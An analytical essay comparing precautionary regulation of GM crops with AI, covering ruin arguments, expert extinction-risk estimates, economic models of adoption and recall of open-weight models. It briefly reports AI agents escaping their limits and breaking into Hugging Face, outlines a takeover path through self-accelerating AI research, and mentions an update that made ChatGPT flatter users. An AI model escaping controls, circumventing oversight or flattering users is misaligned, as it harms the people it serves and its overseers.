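This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, but Taleb and his co-authors apply it to far fewer things than the Wingspread statement does. They exempt vaccines. They also exempt limited use of nuclear power, because a meltdown harms one region and engineers have studied the danger well. Critics of precaution usually treat opposition to nuclear power and opposition to GM crops as the same mistake.

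A small risk of ruin, repeated often enough, makes ruin almost certain if the risk stays the same each time, but not if it falls fast enough. If the first GM crop carries a 0.1% chance of ruin and each new one carries half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however many new crops follow. Developers who test their crops and learn from failures may well reduce the risk in this way. If none of the crops could cause ruin, the total risk is zero.

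Taleb and colleagues are right that a clean safety record proves less than people think. If GM farming carried a 0.1% chance of ruin every year, the world would still have had a 97% chance of avoiding ruin for the first 30 years. Anyone who thinks the true chance is much smaller has to rely on what biologists know about plants, and the paper's treatment of that biology is its weakest part.

The paper's main biological claim is that evolution and traditional breeding change organisms gradually and locally, so a harmful variant dies out before it can spread, whereas genetic engineering makes large changes to crops that farmers then plant across the world. Nathanael Johnson, who reviewed the paper for Grist, replied that evolution has caused global disasters on its own. About 2.5 billion years ago, microbes began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. A new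 kind of microbe is also a leading explanation for the extinction that killed 90% of species at the end of the Permian period. Microbes in soil and water still swap genes between species all the time.

Johnson also pointed out that seed companies distribute conventionally bred seed worldwide too, so banning GM crops would not stop farmers everywhere from growing the same few uniform varieties. Like Henry Miller, many biologists see genetic engineering as continuous with older breeding methods. If they are right, a rule against any chance of ruin would also forbid breeding with radiation, cloning and tissue culture. It would even forbid planting seeds, since every seed has a tiny chance of producing a disastrous plant, and people would starve if nobody planted any.

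Biology also makes some routes to disaster very unlikely. Thousands of years of breeding have left maize seeds stuck to the cob inside a husk, so the plant can hardly spread them, and it is hard to see how it could overrun the planet. Taleb and colleagues answer such objections by comparing risk analysis to roulette, where someone who wants to know the odds asks an expert in probability, not the carpenter who built the wheel. The economist Jayson Lusk, whom Johnson quotes, replied that the expert cannot work out the odds without knowing how the carpenter built the wheel.

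Treating ruin as infinitely bad causes another problem. If planting GM crops has some chance of causing ruin, so does refusing them, for example because a new plant disease might destroy the conventional crops that civilisation depends on. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues compare using GM crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. That is a fair reply if famine is a local harm and the crops might end humanity, but it doesn't help when both options carry a risk of ruin. In that case, the only way to choose is to estimate which risk is larger.

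### What could set AI apart

This history is a problem for anyone who applies the ruin argument to AI. People had been eating GM food for almost 20 years when Taleb and his co-authors applied the argument to GM crops, and nothing since has suggested that they were right. An argument that counts equally against GM crops, plant breeding and AI gives no reason to worry about AI in particular.

Johnson thought AI was a better candidate for precaution than GM crops. He wrote in Grist that if AI found a way to evolve, copy itself and take over the world, this would be a global catastrophe "worthy of precaution", and that people can imagine how it might happen. But people can also imagine an unstoppable weed, so imagination alone doesn't separate the two cases. To distinguish them, it would help to have a causal path with steps that people can examine, tests showing that some of those steps occur,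 and probability estimates from experts.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes such a path. AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems that do this research could speed up the development of their successors, which could become more capable faster than people learn to understand or control them. To cause extinction, such systems would also have to pursue goals that conflict with human survival and gain the means to act on them. Sceptics dispute every step. For example, a shortage of chips or slow experiments might prevent the acceleration. But people can investigate each step separately. Taleb and colleagues describe how GM crops might spread, but they don't explain how that spread could cause human extinction.

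Evidence from tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped their limits, supports only the early part of the path to the worst case. StarLink, a GM maize, also escaped its limits when it got into human food. But the maize could not look for ways around the recall, whereas an AI agent pursuing a goal may look for ways around whatever stops it, and a more capable agent will be better at this.

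### What experts estimate

Nobody seems to have surveyed biologists on the chance that GM crops would end humanity, but several groups have asked similar questions about AI. A 2023 survey of AI researchers is still often cited, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the survey's results for one widely quoted question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 people who disagreed sharply tried to find out why. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

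| Who answered | Outcome | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2026, assuming slow AI progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress | The same | Median 10% |
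| Concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | The same | 0.12% |

The rows describe different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable. Disempowerment might leave everyone alive. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would be the worst in modern history, but the survivors could rebuild, so it would not be ruin.

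Individuals disagree even more than groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

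*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Paul Christiano's earlier estimate as 46%. In September he gave no number, saying only that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific although no data support them. She is right that they are personal judgements, not measured rates. They are also easily distorted, and her own article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the median among AI researchers. People who fear AI are more likely to attend such an event, and probably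 also to take a job in AI safety.

But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide whether to regulate AI. If it doesn't regulate, it is acting as if the risk is small or as if no rule would reduce it, and no better data supports that judgement.

The disagreement can determine whether a restriction is justified. In the invented example, a restriction that delays $200 billion of benefits is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a $100 trillion loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. For someone who puts the total risk at 0.12%, the restriction isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, it is worthwhile if it eliminates more than a hundredth of the risk.

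Supporters of strict rules often cite the size of the risk but say much less about how far their proposal would reduce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to build AI far more capable than people. It reports that 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a good reason to look for a way to reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that governments could agree on a halt and enforce it. The same is true of a more recent survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

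The 2026 forecasts come closer to what the break-even rule needs, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about slow and rapid progress separately. The two medians differ by 8 percentage points by 2100 and by about 0.9 points by 2030, when they are 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

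These gaps probably overstate what a real rule could achieve. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, whereas a short pause might only delay the rapid scenario by a few months. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. An event near the bottom of that range would not justify a $200 billion restriction even if it were certain, so the case for very costly rules depends on larger catastrophes.

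Limiting AI to the role of an assistant would also cost far more than $200 billion if the rapid scenario brings the growth that accelerationists expect. The comparison then depends on how much risk that growth is worth.

### How much risk growth can justify

The economist Charles Jones studied this question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can switch AI off at any time, keeping the income it has reached and facing no further risk, and Jones works out when it should.

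In Jones's model, running AI for another year raises income by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in that year, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. Jones starts the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption at six, based on what people pay to avoid risks to their lives. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the ratio rises, and in the model society should stop running AI when the ratio reaches ten.

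How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to go from six to ten. By then people are about 55 times richer, but there is about a 33% chance that humanity has died out. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists think it does, society should stop after about four and a half years, by which time income has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction is about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio at which society should stop falls to five, and society should never switch AI on because the ratio starts at six.

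The answer changes again if AI also saves lives. When Jones assumes that AI would halve the death rate, people accept a one-time extinction risk of roughly 25% to 30%, even if extra income means little to them. They are taking that risk for longer lives rather than for money. Accelerationists therefore have a much better argument from medicine than from economic growth.

The model's results are very sensitive to its assumed growth and risk rates. It also assumes that society can switch AI off at any time, whereas competing companies and countries may be unable to agree on when to stop. Still, even without treating extinction as infinitely bad, the model implies that very rapid growth may not justify a few per cent risk of it.

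Jones's 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* considers spending to make AI safer instead of stopping its development. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3%. American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth about $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's output. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even without counting any benefit to future generations. As with the break-even rule, this holds only if the spending reduces the risk.

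### When to ban, test or permit

Jones's choice is between running AI and switching it off, but a regulator can also test a product first. Signal detection theory, a statistical method that engineers first used for radar, shows when a test is worth acting on. The regulator should block a product if the test result is more than *k* times as likely to come from a dangerous product as from a safe one, where

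*k* = (chance that it is safe × loss from a false alarm) ÷ (chance that it is dangerous × loss from a missed warning).

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a false alarm again costs $200 billion. If missing the danger would cost $50 billion, *k* is about 400, so the regulator should block the product only if the test result is at least 400 times as likely to come from a dangerous product as from a safe one. Hardly any test gives evidence that strong, so the regulator may as well permit the product. If missing the danger would cost $100 trillion, *k* is about 0.2, and the regulator should block the product unless the result is at least five times as likely to come from a safe product.

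When a test reveals nothing, its result is equally likely whether the product is dangerous or safe, so the regulator bans the product if *k* is below one and permits it if *k* is above one. A small disagreement about the chance of danger can then lead to opposite policies. With the $100 trillion loss, someone who puts that chance at 1% gets a *k* of 0.2 and wants a ban, while someone who puts it at 0.1% gets a *k* of 2 and wants no restriction. This may be one reason the argument over AI is so polarised.

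A good test would lead these two people to the same decision. Both would block a product if its test result were ten times as likely to come from a dangerous product as from a safe one, and both would permit it if the reverse were true. Improving the tests for dangerous AI may therefore do more to settle the dispute than arguing further over whose probability is right.

Taleb and colleagues would reject this approach for anything that threatens ruin. If a missed warning would do infinite harm, *k* is zero and no test result could justify permission. When the possible harm is finite, a regulator can also limit it by allowing a small trial first. This suits a GM crop in an isolated field or an AI tool in one hospital. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because nobody can list everything people will later do with it, so nobody can say how much harm a mistake would do.

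The method also assumes that blocking a product removes the danger. If a less careful company would release something similar a month later, the benefit of blocking the first product is much smaller and *k* is much higher.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. Broughel calls this "Pascal's mugging" in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doubts it, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

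The objection is strongest when the loss has no limit. If a rule cuts the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a million, it is worth $100 million, which would not justify a long delay. But someone who also counts everyone who might live in the future could put the loss from extinction 100,000 times higher. The same reduction in risk would then be worth $10 trillion, even though nobody could measure whether the rule had achieved that reduction.

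Broughel would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He accepts that licences or even bans can make sense when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. A risk of 5% or 10% is not Pascalian, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks. The Pascalian objection therefore does not apply to the danger as many experts see it, though it may apply to particular rules whose effect on that danger is tiny or unknown.

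His demand for evidence is reasonable for the solution, but it is too strict for the problem if it means waiting for proof, because nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance. California's vetoed 2024 bill, for example, dealt with models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist", according to a legislative analysis quoted by Druzin and colleagues. Legislators could not have had direct evidence about such models, but they could ask whether earlier steps toward disaster had begun to appear. Writing in 2023, Broughel himself expected early signs of trouble before any AI apocalypse. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a sign, although people may disagree about what it indicates.

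### Lives lost to slower AI

The same calculation applies to Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths, with lives instead of dollars. Suppose AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a rule delays this by one year. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the rule prevents more deaths than it causes, in expectation, if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points. This ignores people not yet born.

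A more optimistic forecast of AI's benefits raises the threshold. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI would end death altogether, a one-year delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by more than 7. The ten-year figure is more than the entire risk in AI researchers' median answer in 2023. No medicine will save everyone at once, so the real threshold is much lower. But a long pause is still clearly harder to justify than a short one, even for people who take extinction seriously.

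Estimates of the deaths caused by regulatory delay should count only delays to something that is ready for use. Broughel cites Golden Rice as a case in which regulation caused countless deaths, but that rice had breeding problems that had to be solved before it was ready.

### Rules that add risk

A restriction can also raise the risk it is supposed to reduce. Broughel warns that a pause might hold back well-meaning developers while rogue states or hackers carry on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% from careful developers and 1% from careless ones. If a pause lowers the first figure to 2% but raises the second to 2.5% by letting careless developers catch up, the total rises from about 4% to about 4.5%. Supporters could not justify such a pause by stressing how bad extinction would be, because a larger loss makes the added risk worse.

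A country that restricts frontier AI alone may hand the lead to someone it trusts less. GM crops posed less of a problem of this kind, because a European ban cost farmers income but did not make American maize more dangerous. The risk of losing the lead may be why *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, rather than asking for an immediate pause.

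Broughel also argues that governments should by default rely on resilience, meaning letting markets make society richer and better able to cope, instead of trying to prevent the danger. He supports this with a table of eight scenarios. Resilience is the best choice in four of them, either approach could be best in the other four, and prevention is never the clear winner. But this count means little unless we know how likely each scenario is. One of the eight assumes that human-level AI is impossible, and another that it is harmless. Resilience also can't help after extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

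Restrictions on AI could be dangerous in other ways too. Some people have proposed global surveillance to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and Broughel notes that a worldwide totalitarian government would also threaten civilisation. Taleb and his co-authors disagree with Broughel about precaution but share part of this concern. They think it is usually safer to stop a dangerous activity than to add a new system for controlling it, because the new system may have unforeseen harmful effects. On that view, not building a dangerous model is safer than building it and relying on a worldwide system to contain it. But if only such a system could enforce a halt, stopping the activity would require the kind of intervention they warn against.

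## How fast each technology spreads and whether it can be withdrawn

A dangerous technology is easiest to contain if few people are using it when its faults appear and someone can withdraw it. AI is spreading much faster than GM crops did. Whether it is also harder to withdraw depends on how the developer releases it.

### Thirty years of seed and four years of ChatGPT

Farmers planted about 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996. In 2025 they planted a record 216 million, according to figures from the consultancy AgbioInvestor in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Soybean and maize made up 84% of that area, according to a chart from Japan's agriculture ministry. ISAAA, which counts slightly differently, put the 2024 total at almost 219 million hectares, as cited in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*.

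OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot gained a million users in five days, and had 100 million weekly users within a year and 800 million by October 2025 (Moon, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). By December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews (2026), citing Bloomberg.

After three decades, GM crops cover roughly one in seven of the world's nearly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, while ChatGPT, after four years, reaches roughly one in seven of the world's about 8.2 billion people each week. This comparison overstates AI's relative spread, because a farmer sows a whole field with GM seed, whereas a weekly user may have asked ChatGPT only one question.

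Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI daily.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the initial uptake of AI as historically unprecedented but its integration into work as much less advanced. A fault in a chatbot can therefore reach a billion people within days, but a fault that matters only when AI runs a company's core operations would take longer to spread. Some forecasters expect approval rules, liability and the need to reorganise work to keep integration slow. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable productivity gains.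 Others think advanced AI will solve many of the problems of putting it to use, so earlier technologies may be a poor guide.

### Why seed takes longer

GM crops could also spread quickly once farmers had suitable seed. *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, by De Grazia, Rada and Graff, measured how long GM seed took to go from 10% to 90% of the area planted with a crop.

| Crop and country | Reached 10% | Reached 90% | Years between |
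|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean, Argentina | 1998 | 2001 | 3 |
| Soybean, United States | 1997 | 2007 | 10 |
| Cotton, India | 2005 | 2011 | 6 |
| Cotton, United States | 1996 | 2010 | 14 |
| Maize, Brazil | 2009 | 2022 | 13 |
| Maize, United States | 1998 | 2013 | 15 |
| Maize, Canada | 1998 | 2020 | 22 |

GM crops also often took years to spread from one country to another. GM maize reached 10% of the American crop in 1998 but did not reach that share in Colombia until 2011. Regulation causes some of this lag, but breeders also have to cross the new trait into local varieties, as they did with Golden Rice.

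They then have to multiply the seed. Suppose each kilogram of seed produces 100 kilograms at harvest. A company that starts with 10 kilograms has 100 tonnes after two harvests and 10,000 tonnes after three. If farmers sow 20 kilograms per hectare, 10,000 tonnes is enough for 500,000 hectares. The company can't multiply the seed much faster, because the plants need a season to grow.

A developer can copy a finished model in minutes, and an update to a hosted service reaches all its users almost at once. AI has physical limits too, since serving a billion people takes many chips and a lot of electricity. But those limits restrict how much people can use a model more than how soon they can start.

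### Recalling rice

In July 2006 Bayer told the US government that it had found traces of an unapproved GM rice, LLRICE 601, in a conventional variety called Cheniere. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the case in *Genetically Engineered Crops: Agencies Are Proposing Changes to Improve Oversight* (2008). A research site in Louisiana had grown both rices between 1999 and 2001, but investigators could not establish whether they had mixed there. In December 2006 another conventional variety tested positive for GM material, which turned out to come from a different unapproved Bayer rice.

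Several leading importers banned some American rice or demanded tests. According to Endres and Johnson's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (2011), rice futures fell by nearly 14% and American rice disappeared from European shelves. The campaign group Greenpeace put the cost at between $741 million and $1.29 billion in *Rice Producers Pay for Accidental Release of Bayer’s Genetically-Engineered Rice* (2010). Claims Journal (2011) reported that Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay $750 million to settle lawsuits involving more than 11,000 farmers, exporters, mills and others.

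Federal agencies found no harm to health, and the rice closely resembled GM varieties they had already reviewed. The cost came from lost sales rather than illness, so critics of precaution can reasonably blame most of it on importers who refused a harmless product. But if the rice had been dangerous, people would have been eating it for some time before anyone noticed, and nobody would have known where else to look for it.

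Seed can be withdrawn, though it can be hard to find. Farmers must sow maize, rice and cotton again for every crop, so a variety dies out if people stop planting it. American tests in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of StarLink, the maize recalled in 2000. In Burkina Faso, farmers rapidly took up GM cotton from 2008, but its bolls gave less fibre than conventional ones. De Grazia and colleagues recount that the country's cotton companies planned to cut the supply of GM seed over three years and return to conventional cotton by 2018.

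Plants that survive without farmers are harder to remove. The GAO describes how pollen from a test site of herbicide-tolerant creeping bentgrass, a lawn grass, fertilized wild relatives. Even if a company stops selling such a grass, the wild plants can still pass on the trait.

### Recalling a model

Most people use AI through a hosted service. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and withdrew it within a week, faster than any seed company could withdraw a crop.

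Switching off a popular model can still be difficult for other reasons. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it soon restored access for paying customers. A company whose products depend on a model may resist its withdrawal even more strongly. Withdrawal also can't undo what people have already done with a model, such as breaking into a computer or publishing a false story.

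Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can no longer shut the model down. Anyone who has downloaded the trained parameters can keep running the model, alter it and pass it on. The copies do not need replanting, and nobody has a list of who holds them. In this respect an open-weight model is harder to recall than contaminated rice, though the developer can stop hosting the file and make new copies somewhat harder to find.

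The time for caution is therefore before the weights become public. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and made the weights public on 4 November.

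This shows that a developer can take precautions without a long delay or a ban. But the precaution was modest, since the previous model had scored only 33%. Someone with the weights and suitable training material could probably restore some of the lost skill. If 81% is too high, Moonshot can't lower it in the copies people already have.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of providing benefits worth 10 a year for ten years and a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm of 200. Without discounting, adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70. If society can learn within a year whether the technology is safe, it can wait and adopt the technology only if it is. Waiting gives up a year of benefits but avoids the harm, so its expected value is 0.9 × 90, or 81.

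The answer changes if people can withdraw the technology early enough to limit the harm to 5, or if nobody can learn the truth without using it:

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is irreversible; waiting reveals the truth | 70 | 81 |
| Early withdrawal limits harm to 5; waiting reveals the truth | 89.5 | 81 |
| Harm is irreversible; only use reveals the truth | 70 | 61 |

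In the last case, society gives up a year of benefits by waiting and then takes the same risk anyway. Delay makes a technology safer only if someone uses the time to learn something or to prepare for the harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for adopting a technology slowly when its harm is irreversible. In the paper's model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and an industry using it then may be unable to switch back. Under the model, an industry should adopt the new technology once the extra output from it that year exceeds the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the industry gets stuck and by the value of everything it would then lose.

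In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. An industry using the technology therefore starts with a 0.5% chance per year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of being hit by a disaster and unable to stop. This chance falls as time passes without a disaster, because people become more confident that none is coming. After 20 years without one, the chance that a disaster is coming has dropped from 20% to about 8%. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and it takes about 40 years before every industry should be using the technology.

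That figure assumes output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, the better technology should take longer to adopt fully, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little compared with a disaster that would spoil all of it. Their equation implies that the least dangerous industries should still start earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, so the case for extra caution applies to the most dangerous uses.

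The 40 to 60 years are not a realistic timetable for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from switching at first, whereas AI is already better than older tools at many jobs. The result also depends on the assumption that society discovers whether a disaster is coming just with the passage of time, however few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that people might learn more from early use.

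### Learning by using it

The economist Joshua Gans challenges that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and models the case where only real use reveals the harm. In his model, wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to be discovered. If people can then stop using the technology, the best policy may be to adopt it quickly, even when it initially seems not worth the risk.

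Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. Someone who expected to learn nothing from using it would use it only if the chance of harm were below 25%. But if full use in the first period reveals any harm, society can stop before the second, so trying it is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. At exactly 40%, the expected loss of 0.6 in the first period cancels the expected gain of 0.6 in the second, when society continues only if AI is safe.

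Gans too finds that slower adoption can be best when adoption is irreversible. He therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about the facts of how people discover AI's faults and whether they can withdraw it in time. His example of rapid learning also assumes that the harm shows up within one period. If the harm takes ten years to appear, people may by then depend on the technology too heavily to give it up.

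Researchers found a Brazil-nut allergen in a GM soybean before anyone sold it, but glyphosate-resistant weeds became a widespread problem only after years of spraying. AI developers can similarly test in advance whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but they can hardly test how a billion people will come to rely on it.

A small trial has some of the advantages of both waiting and using the technology. Suppose the technology worth 10 a year in the earlier example is used at a tenth of full scale for the first year, and this shows whether it is harmful and limits any harm to 20. The trial is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 90) − 0.1 × 20, or 79.9. That is nearly as good as waiting when waiting also shows whether the technology is harmful, and much better than adopting it fully at once. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments of this kind and efforts to make AI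 adoption easier to reverse.

GM crops had a trial of this kind without anyone imposing it. The 1.7 million hectares planted in 1996 were less than 1% of today's area, so a serious fault in the first year's crop would have affected comparatively few farms. A popular AI model can reach most of its eventual users in weeks, so someone has to arrange a limited trial. One way is to host an open-weight model for several months before publishing the weights, rather than the 12 days that Moonshot allowed. People could use the model and report faults while the developer could still withdraw it. But researchers and companies that need their own copy would have to wait, and the trial would not show what people could do by retraining the model.

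Regulators could also cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proves that this gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it ignores harm to others. The company may always expand more slowly than the cap allows, so it can still stop if bad news arrives. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supports the related policy of combining a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on experiments.

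These results apply only if a regulator can enforce the limit. Enforcement is feasible for a hosted service with a known number of users, but much harder after a company has published a model's weights, because the company no longer controls how widely people use the model.

### What one jurisdiction's caution achieves

Europe refused to grow most GM crops but went on importing them as animal feed. Many countries have approved GM crops more readily for import than for cultivation. Of the GM approvals that de Grazia and colleagues counted worldwide between 1992 and 2024, 74% were for import. Europe's caution kept most of its own fields free of GM crops and any harm they might do there, but it did not prevent such harm in the countries that grew its feed.

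AI rules have the same limitation. A European rule on hiring software can protect European applicants wherever the developer is based, because the employer is in Europe and has to obey it. A European ban on training models that are good at hacking would protect Europeans much less, because Moonshot could still train one in China, and anyone could download it and attack a European hospital from a third country.

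If a country that does 40% of the world's most dangerous AI development bans it, and three-quarters of that work moves abroad, the world total falls by only 10%. Under the break-even rule, the ban's benefit is only that 10% reduction, minus any extra risk if the work has moved to less careful developers.

A ban on AI development may also harm a country's citizens less than opponents claim. If they can still use foreign AI, they keep many of the benefits, as European livestock farmers kept their cheap imported soy. The loss then falls mainly on the country's own developers. A country that bans use as well as development gives up far more.

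A large market can sometimes influence foreign producers. In the rice case, importers' refusals cost American growers so much that Bayer paid $750 million, which gave every seed company a reason to keep its trial crops contained. Anthropic likewise chose to watermark text worldwide after the EU required marking. But this influence works only on companies that want to sell to that market, so it has little effect on a developer that gives its model away and none on criminals who use the model.

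### How speed changes the cost of delay

When a technology spreads rapidly, caution prevents more harm but also forgoes more benefit. Suppose two technologies are equally valuable at full use, but one reaches full use immediately and the other grows steadily for 20 years. If a harm takes two years to recognise, everyone is using the fast technology by then, while the slow one has reached only a tenth of its eventual use, so governments have much less time to react to the fast one.

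Over the first ten years, however, a one-year delay reduces the fast technology's total benefit by 10 and the slow one's by only 5, which is the slow one's benefit in the tenth year. The slow technology eventually loses a full year's benefit too, but much later.

For AI, the loss from a delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. If a rule holds back every new model by a year, users still have last year's models, so they lose only the improvement between the two. That improvement is large when AI advances quickly, and it may be all that matters to a patient whose disease only the newer model can help diagnose.

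The length of a safety review therefore matters more for AI than it did for crops. In the example of the technology with a 10% chance of irreversible harm, adopting at once was worth 70, and a year's review that revealed whether the technology was harmful was worth 81. A three-month review that worked equally well would be worth almost 88. A review of 686 days, the American average for 26 GM crops, would be worth about 73. A review of 995 days, the EU average for the same crops, would be worth about 65, less than adopting the technology without review.
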